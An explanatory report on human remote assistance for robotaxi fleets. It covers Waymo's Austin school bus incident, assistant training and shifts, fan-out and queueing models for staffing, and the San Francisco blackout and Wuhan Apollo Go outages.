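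The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not cover what the assistant could see, how long the assistant took to answer or why the answer was "No". The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore goes further than the investigators have. Investigators are treating the event as one of a series, since Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen such violations in Austin by the time the NTSB opened its investigation in January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

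### What the car could have rejected

Waymo told Markey that its ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions". Zoox promised more broadly that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. The Waymo car in Austin did act on such guidance, though Zoox's promise covered only its own robotaxi.

If a child had stepped out from behind the bus, the Waymo car might well have braked regardless of the assistant's answer. Checking that answer was much harder, because it supplied the information the car lacked. The software had detected a possible school bus with active signals, and the car had stopped for it. To reject the assistant's "No", the software would have had to give more weight to its own uncertain detection than to a firm human answer, and the company had set up the request because it expected the human to judge better.

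Waymo's statement can therefore be accurate but offer little protection here, because it concerns suggested paths and the assistant in Michigan did not suggest one. Companies should make separate claims about the paths assistants suggest and the facts they supply. The evidence for the claim about facts is poor so far. Waymo and May Mobility declined to tell Markey about events in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional wrote that it had no such crashes or near-misses.

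Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, rejects the idea that remote assistants have no safety role. His *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* traces the idea to the AVSC's guidance and proposes a set of roles that includes "decider" as well as "operator" and "supervisor". The Austin case supports him. The software did all the driving, in SAE's sense, but the stopped car moved because a person gave it false information.

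The software in use at the time would not have made the assistant unnecessary either. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had recalled it a month earlier because it could determine, without human input, that the car was blocking a stopped bus and should move on. Federal regulators have since opened a query into whether the fix worked.

### Training, shifts and rest

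The companies' letters to Markey contain a fair amount of detail on how they prepare remote staff and keep them alert.

| Company | Training before live work | Typical shift | Breaks | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, replays of real events, supervised live work; a test for each type of request | 9 hours, day or night | Log out when tired | Sampled reviews, monthly coaching, recertification every six months |
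| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12 hours, day or night, 3 or 4 days in a row | Lunch and further breaks away from the desk | Performance metrics, recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | Multi-day boot camp, simulation, then live vehicles on closed and public roads | About 8 hours, daytime | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Managers observe live; errors become simulations |
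| Motional | About 60 days, including closed-course practice | Not given | Not given | Completed sessions, time to connect and resolve |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Random and weekly audits |

Certification by task is the most useful idea in the table, but it does not guarantee a right answer. By Waymo's account, the software offers a request only to assistants certified for that task, so the assistant in Michigan must have been certified for the school bus question.

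Aurora's long shifts are harder to assess. The rotation averages 42 hours a week and gives staff three or four days off, and two shifts a day mean fewer handovers than three. But Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that risk was about 27% higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour ones, and about 30% higher at night than in the morning. These figures should not be applied directly to Aurora, because they measure industrial accidents and injuries rather than wrong answers given at a desk. They are still a good reason for Aurora to compare its specialists' errors in the first and last two hours of a night shift, which its recordings should allow.

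May Mobility's break rule is the strictest. Its assistants work shifts of eight and a quarter hours, including 80 minutes of breaks. They also fill in a questionnaire on rest and sobriety before each shift, and a manager assesses them. This is easier for May Mobility because its assistants work only in the daytime. Waymo relies on assistants to notice their own fatigue and log out, after which the software immediately stops sending them requests. Fixed breaks seem safer, because tired people don't always judge their own fatigue well.

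Every three months, Waymo tests a random 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol. If each draw is independent, about 9% of staff would go a whole year without a test, but nobody could know in advance that they would be among them. Aurora tests applicants and anyone a manager reasonably suspects. It also promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns, and it investigates errors for faults in its tools as well as in the person. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. This prevents the assistant from repeating the mistake before retraining, but it also gives staff a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

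Performance measures also need care. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, but they may make more mistakes if managers press for speed. Motional's letter mentions successfully completed sessions and the time taken to resolve them. On those measures alone, a session like the one in Austin could look like a success, because the assistant answered and the car drove on. Random sampling also misses most mistakes, since a team that reviews one session in a hundred will find about one mistake in a hundred. It would be better to review every answer that let a car proceed past a possible school bus, since there cannot be very many of them.

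The TÜV SÜD audit covered some of this. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed both training and daily practice. The AVSC document they used is only 25 pages long and contains suggestions on training. AVSC (2026), which has fuller guidance on training and human factors, came out nine months after Waymo announced the audit result. Waymo's announcement includes no error rate, distribution of answer times, or results from testing assistants on difficult scenes. The audit therefore supports the claim that Waymo has a sound process and follows it, but nothing in the published result would have helped anyone predict the Austin error, which happened about two months after the announcement.

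### Catching a wrong answer

Wrongly letting a car go is more dangerous than wrongly telling it to stay put. If the assistant in Michigan had wrongly answered "Yes" about an ordinary parked bus, an empty car would have lost some time, but a wrong "No" can put a car beside children who are crossing the street. A company can accept the cautious answer at once and require an extra check only for the permissive one, which limits the added work.

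One such check is a second reviewer. Two people who are each wrong once in a thousand answers would both be wrong once in a million if their errors were independent, but the gain would be much smaller because both would see the same poor picture and read the same ambiguous prompt. The delay is modest if they work at the same time. If an answer takes 5 seconds on average, waiting for the slower person might take 7 or 8 seconds, compared with about 10 if the second person starts after the first has finished. If they disagree, the car should wait. The bigger drawback is that these requests take twice as much staff time, which leaves fewer people for the rest of the queue.

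A less demanding option is to ask for evidence. Instead of answering "Yes" or "No", the assistant would mark the bus's lights and stop arm on the picture and say whether each was active. This might add 3 to 5 seconds, a guess that a company could test in an afternoon. Marking directs the assistant to the right part of the picture and separates the two questions that the Austin prompt combined. It also lets the car check the answer. If the assistant marks the stop arm as folded but the car's cameras have detected it extended, the software can keep the car stopped and ask someone else. Staff in a hurry may still click without looking, and marking doesn't help if the picture is too poor to show the lights.

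The third option is for the car to wait until its own sensors show that the lights are off and the stop arm is in, whatever the assistant says. A school bus usually takes a minute or two to load, though a stop on a special-needs route, like the one in another Austin incident two days later, can take longer. The delay matters very little when the car is empty, as it was on January 12. The software may mistake a parked bus for an active one, so the wait needs a time limit, after which two people have to agree before the car moves.

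Waiting causes more problems when it becomes a general rule. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed, and wait until someone does. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that during the San Francisco power failure of December 20, 2025, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, but some were by cars waiting for an answer while requests piled up. Cars should therefore wait by default only in the few situations where a wrong answer could kill someone and a stationary car endangers nobody. A stopped school bus is one such situation, but a railroad crossing qualifies only if the car has stopped short of the tracks, because a car on the tracks has to leave whether or not anyone has answered.

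## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Whether a company has enough staff to get a second opinion on every stopped school bus depends on how many vehicles each person already supports. Robotics researchers call the maximum number one person can handle the "fan-out", and they had a formula for it well before driverless taxis carried passengers.

### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes fan-out as an estimate of how many robots a user can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold, and interaction time as how long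 the person then needs to bring it back to its best.

When someone finishes helping one robot, they have the whole neglect time free for others, and NT/IT interactions fit into it. Adding the original robot gives the formula:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a vehicle drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the person can help 40 other vehicles in the meantime, so the fan-out is 41. Olsen and Goodrich get the same result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT). That share is 2.4% here, so 41 vehicles take up all of the person's time.

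Forty-one vehicles is an upper limit, because a person supervising that many would never have a free moment, and their requests could never overlap. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues require that each robot's neglect time be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If each vehicle takes 30 seconds of attention, one that needs it every two minutes would limit the group to five, even if the other four could run alone for hours.

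Neglect time also depends on how a company uses its vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it better at its task. A taxi company could similarly increase its fan-out by keeping its cars on easy streets, without improving its software.

### The cost of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention (WT):

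fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a 30-second wait, the fan-out in the example falls from 41 to 21. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three sources of delay. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the person helps another one, or because the person has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the person works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as part of the interaction time.

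One experiment measured how long aircraft waited for attention from the person supervising them. Its 12 participants, mostly cadets and officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defenses, and the software gave different groups different amounts of help. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, 82 seconds during the interaction itself, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed a problem. Including these delays cut the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

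Each group had only three people, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also present their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. The large share of unnoticed problems is still informative for road fleets. A robotaxi that requests help removes most of the delay in noticing problems, except for those it fails to recognize.

With 21 vehicles, the person in the example is busy only half the time, because the revised formula treats a vehicle's waiting time as if it used up the person's time too. That makes sense if the vehicle is waiting because the person hasn't noticed the problem, but less sense if it is waiting because the person is busy with another vehicle. The formula also takes the wait as an input, although in practice the wait depends on how many vehicles there are. Queueing theory calculates the wait instead of assuming it.

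### A shared pool of staff

Waymo's assistants work from a common pool, so the useful calculation is how many vehicles the whole pool can supervise. Call centers have the same kind of staffing problem, and *Telephone Call Centers*, by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reviews methods for solving it.

The workload is the arrival rate (the number of requests per hour) multiplied by the handling time (how long each request occupies a person). For example, 4,200 requests an hour at 30 seconds each make 35 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 35 people busy on average. With 70 people on duty, utilization, the share of time that staff spend handling requests, would be 50%.

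Average utilization does not reveal how long requests wait, because they arrive unevenly. The usual tool for this is the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. It gives the probability that everyone is busy when a request arrives. If the workload is *a* people and *c* people are on duty:

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

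where S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! and X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The terms in S represent the situations in which at least one person is free, and X represents those in which nobody is. The average wait, counting requests that do not wait at all, is P(wait) × handling time/(c − a). For 30-second requests, the formula gives these averages:

| Utilization | 1 person | 10 people | 70 people |
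|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Practically none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds | Practically none |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |

For one person working alone at 50% utilization, the average wait is 30 seconds, the same as in the example with 21 vehicles. If ten people pool their requests at the same utilization, the wait almost disappears.

In a pool of 70 staff, requests would hardly wait even if staff were busy 90% of the time. The limit for a large fleet is therefore more likely to be the workload people can sustain. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those operators were supervising vehicles, and answering short questions may be easier or harder to sustain. Still, 70% seems a sensible ceiling until a company has measured its own error rates.

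Certification reduces the number of operators who can answer a given question. If only ten people on a shift are certified to answer a certain kind of question, the wait for an answer is the same as it would be in a pool of ten, even when other operators are free.

Fleet size also affects how many cars one person can supervise. Suppose each car needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. A fleet of 20 needs two people on duty to keep the average wait to about 2 seconds, or one person for every 10 cars. A fleet of 1,000 identical cars needs 36 people, each busy 70% of the time, or one for every 28 cars. The larger company's ratio looks almost three times as good, even though the software is the same.

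A company also has to employ many more people than are on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and more once breaks, leave and training are included. Keeping seventy people on duty at all times takes roughly 300 employees or more.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. They did not in the San Francisco power failure, and a staffing level that works on an ordinary day may be inadequate for such an event. Requests can also arrive in groups by design. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study a proposed system in which a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its current state to a remote center. Software there simulates several ways the scene might develop, and different people each give an instruction for one of them, so the car has an answer ready for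 whichever occurs. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks. Daw and colleagues expect larger batches to be safer, since they cover more possibilities and allow several people to answer the same question.

When tasks arrive in batches, a center needs more staff than its average workload suggests. Suppose a center has 35 people busy on average and wants enough staff for all but the rarest peaks, perhaps three standard deviations above the average. It needs about 53 people if tasks arrive one at a time, but about 75 if they arrive nine at a time. Assigning two reviewers to a school bus question creates a batch of only two, which requires far fewer extra staff. Daw and colleagues found that even with batches, remote centers are substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

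### What Waymo's figures allow

Commentators have put Waymo's ratio at 43 vehicles per person, which is its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 divided by the 70 or so remote staff on duty. This ratio is a poor measure of workload, because a parked or charging car rarely needs help, and some of the 70 may be busy with the aftermath of a collision.

The mileage gives a better estimate of how many cars are moving. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 mph including stops, which is only a guess, about 1,600 cars are moving at an average moment, or 23 for each person on duty. At 20 mph, it would be 17. The true number is higher when some of those staff are busy with other duties, and it also changes through the day. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so the number of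 cars per person may be quite different on a Friday evening than before dawn on a Tuesday.

Measuring miles per staff-hour avoids having to decide which cars to count. Keeping 70 people on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 11,760 staff-hours, so each staff-hour supports about 340 miles of driving. If a request takes 30 seconds and staff are busy half the time, each person can handle 60 requests an hour. Waymo's staff could then answer one request for every 5.7 miles driven. That is about 700,000 requests a week, or between one and two per ride.

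This is a bound on capacity, and Waymo's cars may ask for help far less often. The bound depends heavily on how long each request takes. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", and if that means 10 seconds, the same staff could answer a request every 1.9 miles. If requests take a minute on average, they could answer one every 11 miles. Time spent on collisions and other duties would lower the capacity further.

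Seventy people cannot drive more than a thousand cars at the same time, so the claim that Waymo's cars are secretly remote-controlled is wrong. But the staffing figures are compatible with anything from a request for help every couple of miles to almost none, so they do not show that help is rare.

### The rate that companies will not disclose

The rate at which vehicles request human help would show how many of them one person can supervise, but all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose it. Markey had asked for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan.

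Their reasons differ. Waymo calls the rate a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also says the raw number is not material to judging the software, partly because the software resolves most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility says its rate changes constantly and that, without a standard definition, companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead. Nuro cites security, privacy and proprietary information, and Tesla cites trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, but offered to brief Markey's staff on proprietary details.

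In its letter, Waymo lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information it considers confidential, but it also gives the number of staff on duty and the size of the fleet. Presumably it wants to protect a more precise ratio.

The objection about definitions is a good one, because a company that counts every request will report a much higher number than one that counts only those a person answered, even if their staff do the same work. The commercial objection also has some force, since requests per mile, tracked over time, would show which company was improving fastest. Neither objection is a strong reason to withhold the number from a regulator, who could define it and keep it confidential. Waymo's complaint was that a letter to a senator might be published without legal protection.

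Markey's office argues that companies that make bold claims about safety should tell the public how much their cars depend on people, especially Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely. A more practical reason for disclosure is that the frequency of a rare human error depends on how many questions assistants answer. If assistants gave 700,000 answers a week and one in 100,000 wrongly let a car proceed, there would be seven such errors every week. Without knowing the number of answers, a regulator cannot tell whether the Austin school bus error was one among thousands of similar questions or one among millions.

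A low rate of help requests would not prove that the cars drive well. A company can lower the rate by making its software request help less often, which would be dangerous if the software is overconfident. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and publishing a single number could give Waymo a reason to stop those requests. The rate also combines questions about whether a car is clean with questions about whether a lane is closed.

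A more useful disclosure would cover only requests that a person answered, sorted by type, and give the share that changed what the car did. It would also include the handling time and the longest waits, such as the slowest 1%, because an average can hide a car that stood in an intersection for ten minutes. Markey's question about input that altered the driving plan was close to this and was probably the more useful half of what he asked.

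### Ratios in other places

In December 2023, trial guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport required at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Human Progress, a website that quotes a newsletter called The AV Market Strategist, attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and says that regulators have since loosened it. By the same account, the Chinese company Pony.ai told investors in early 2025 that it had reached one remote operator for every 20 vehicles and was aiming for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

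Waymo, at 43, may be ahead of its Chinese competitors, as the newsletter concludes, but these numbers do not establish it. If Pony.ai counts only vehicles in service, its 20 is close to the rough estimate of 23 for Waymo's moving cars. Pony.ai also had a smaller fleet, which makes a high ratio harder to reach. And a Chinese remote safety operator may have to watch vehicles that a Waymo assistant would see only after a request.

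American states let companies decide how many vehicles each operator supervises. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that some states require remote operators to be available when companies test cars with nobody aboard, but no jurisdiction requires one operator per vehicle. Such a rule would remove most of the economic reason for a driverless fleet, since companies could save money only by hiring operators where wages are lower.

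Driving vehicles remotely takes far more people than advising them does. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models remotely driven trucks and finds that losses rise steeply when there are fewer than 0.6 drivers per truck. At 0.5, or one driver for two trucks, the average wait stays below 20 minutes. A freight company might accept that delay for a truck parked at a depot, but it would be far too long for a taxi carrying a passenger.

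Laboratory studies also produce small numbers. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely by having a person guide between one and four of them through road works. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in *Fan-out*, an older study by Olsen and Wood, performance leveled off at about eight simulated robots. These experiments test how many machines a person can look after when several need attention in a short time. A Waymo assistant deals with one car at a time, so a laboratory limit of four or eight does not contradict 20 or 40 per person in a fleet.

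A regulator trying to ensure that a fleet has enough staff would do better to limit waiting time and utilization than to fix a ratio of people to cars. One person for every three cars is wasteful if the cars seldom need help, and one for every 20 may be too few if they need it every few minutes. Under limits on waiting and utilization, the required number of staff changes automatically when the software improves or the company moves into a harder city. But the company must report how long its cars wait, whereas a regulator can check a ratio by counting people and cars.

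## When many vehicles need help at once

A limit on waiting time is hardest to meet when hundreds of cars need help within a few minutes. The usual reason is a common-cause failure, a single fault or outside event that disables many vehicles at once. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025 and to Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan, China, in March 2026.

A company can handle many separate breakdowns well and still learn almost nothing about how often a shared fault will stop many cars at once. Suppose it has 1,000 cars that fail independently, each stuck for one minute in every thousand. On average one car is stuck, and the chance that 100 are stuck at the same moment is effectively zero. But a shared fault can stop 100 cars within a minute.

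### Why staffing for the average fails

In the earlier example of 70 staff and 30-second requests, 4,200 requests an hour kept half the staff busy. At 8,400, the staff have no spare time to catch up after a burst of requests, so the queue grows without limit. At 10,000, it grows by 1,600 requests every hour, and after two hours a car that asks for help waits about 23 minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 4,200 an hour, the staff need 46 minutes to clear the backlog.

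An emergency can also make each request take longer. If a confusing scene takes a minute to judge instead of 30 seconds, capacity halves, and the ordinary load of 4,200 requests an hour fills it. Waiting then creates more requests, because the cars behind one stopped in an intersection may need help getting around it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sometimes requested human confirmation first, a precaution the company had introduced during its early deployment and had not yet adapted to a larger fleet.

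Waymo executives told a city hearing on March 2, 2026, that the cars had managed the early part of the blackout without much trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the blackout lasted into the evening, they said, requests for confirmation overloaded the remote staff, and cars stood at intersections waiting for answers.

The clock times below come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of several city departments. Only the time of the mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

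| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:36 | The first crew reaches a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks another unit on its way there |
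| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher who called about that car is still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stalled cars |

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3:00 and 8:00 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. City records list 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these counts are too low, because city staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

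Waymo had to retrieve about 63 cars by hand. It told regulators that 96% of the 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes ended when the car drove on, and SFMTA inferred that up to 64 did not. The summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives "at least 63". Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stoppages, not cars, since only 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area. According to the summary, first responders made at least two of the removals, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved cars.

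The published numbers do not fully explain the overload. Even if every dark signal crossed and every long stoppage had involved a separate 30-second request, the requests would have taken about 72 hours of work, or roughly one hour for each of the 70 or so people Waymo has on duty worldwide. Those people were also serving other cities, and perhaps only some were certified to answer this kind of question. The requests may also have come in a short burst, or taken much longer than usual.

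Another possibility is a poor system for ranking and assigning requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this can cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Waymo has since introduced what SFCTA calls a triage-type system, which suggests that ordering was at least part of the problem.

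Lost connections may have contributed too. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G service failed, the cars lost contact with their base, and most then pulled over and parked. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Both explanations could be true in different parts of the city, but they call for different repairs because a car with no connection cannot add a request to a queue.

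### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said that it did not look like a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo first responded that it would make sure its technology adjusted to traffic during such events. It later said that it had not stopped sooner because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations rather than cancel trips in progress, and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

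Koopman's argument seems stronger. Managers had set up the cars to request confirmation back when the fleet was smaller, and Waymo could have ended the practice, or paused new rides while letting passengers finish their trips. Dispatchers had been calling the hotline for nearly three hours when Waymo suspended service, although one blocked fire engine at 2:20 p.m. did not prove there was a citywide problem. The suspension came nine minutes after the mayor's text. Lurie said he asked the company to take its cars off the road and it complied, whereas Waymo linked the decision to the city's appeal to residents to stay off the streets.

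Within days, Waymo promised to revise its emergency procedures, update its training for first responders, and give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" and called the delay in contacting the city unacceptable. Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training. But its representatives would not tell the supervisors how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond, so the city cannot tell whether the changes are enough.

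### The Wuhan failure

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Wuhan's traffic police began to receive reports of Apollo Go cars stopped in the road. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of the cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. A traffic officer quoted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Express Tribune, 2026), a Reuters report, put the number at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, though some videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

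Lu Guanggu, a passenger, gave the fullest account to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer. After half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency line responded.

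Other riders had similar trouble. One told Chinese media that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a customer service agent claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction and offered to investigate only if given a vehicle number. An agent who sees one car at a time cannot recognize a common-cause failure, and may send help as if the fault were limited to that car.

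The police's preliminary finding was that a "system failure" caused the stoppage. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. Nobody has officially confirmed this. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but as of September 5 Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

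In response to the failure, China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide in April. Companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, begin new trials or enter new cities, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Three government bodies told cities to carry out a full safety review, which ended in late June. By July 23 permits had gradually resumed in some cities, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Riders in Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars again from early August, at first only in three districts away from the city's busiest parts. Authorities have also proposed new road safety legislation with duties for autonomous vehicles and their makers, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety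 Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database.

The two failures need different remedies. In San Francisco, most of the stalled cars could drive on once they had an answer, so fewer questions from the cars or more staff would have shortened the delay. In Wuhan, if Zhu is right, more staff could have answered the phones but would have done little for the cars, because advice could not reach them. In both cities the cars and the help lines failed together, and a company that plans for each separately will underestimate how serious such a failure will be.

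### A safe stop can block a city

A single car that cannot tell what to do should usually stop. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan cars' stopping as a deliberate safety measure. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought its designers might not have allowed for the effect on traffic when many cars stop at once.

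Even a small share of blocked intersections can delay emergency services. If one intersection in a hundred is blocked, a fire engine that has to cross 20 of them has an 18% chance of reaching a blocked one. The need for fire engines rises at the same time. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. An earthquake would presumably block more intersections and lead to more emergency calls.

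Smith wants SAE to tighten its definition of a minimal risk condition, which a stop in the current lane can satisfy. He has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement, and that a system that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3. This change would give companies a reason to make their cars pull over without help. The problem would remain on an elevated highway with no shoulder, where a car must either stop in the lane or drive on to the next exit with a fault of unknown severity.

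### Planning for a surge

The quickest remedy is to stop cars from requesting human confirmation in situations they can handle themselves. Waymo's outage update does this for dark traffic lights. This removes a human check at intersections where other drivers may be behaving unpredictably, so a company should keep confirmations for cases such as a stopped school bus. The company could switch off confirmations for dark signals when several cars report them in the same area, since waiting for the city to declare an emergency could waste an hour. An update for power failures may not help in other crises, though. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations.

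The next step is to refuse new rides. This loses revenue and leaves people without transport when they may need it most, since the blackout also forced the city's trains to cut service. Refusing new rides early, while finishing those in progress, limits the harm to people already in a car. It does not clear the streets by itself, as the reports after 5:55 p.m. show.

Cars therefore have to leave the road while they still can. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves so that they would not add to the congestion. Parking 829 cars takes about 5 kilometers of curb if each needs 6 meters. An empty car returning to a depot also has to cross the same dark intersections as one with a passenger. A company can choose parking areas in advance, away from fire stations and hospitals. But acting early means it will sometimes take its cars off the road for an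 outage that ends in ten minutes.

A car that can connect to more than one cellular network, or to a satellite, is less likely to lose its link, but every vehicle then needs extra equipment and subscriptions. These connections do not help if the company's central servers fail, so the servers need a backup that does not share their software or power supply. In either case, the car should be able to pull over without a link. A company can program a car to do this even where regulators require a link, though Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, blames regulators for requiring a 5G connection.

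*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by Cyprus Mail, reports that Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Trained staff on call are the expensive part of such a backup because they cost money every day, and they help only if they can log in before the queue grows too long to manage. Borrowing assistants from other duties is faster, provided they already hold the right certification.

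Hiring enough recovery crews for an emergency would also leave almost all of them idle on a normal day. If retrieving a car from gridlock takes 45 minutes, which is a guess, 63 cars need about 47 crew-hours, or 24 crews to finish within two hours. When a company employs fewer, firefighters and police do the work, and the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that they were becoming "default roadside assistance". Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* includes Waymo's reply that first responders had asked to be able to move its cars and that the company did not want this to become the default.

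A separate line for first responders would be much cheaper. The city's dispatchers spent 156 minutes on Waymo's hotline in about five hours, mostly on hold. Even if they had been talking the whole time, one person who took no other calls would have been busy for about half of those five hours. Police and fire crews in the field may have called too, so two or three people would be safer. They would also need the authority to put a car that blocks an ambulance at the front of the queue.

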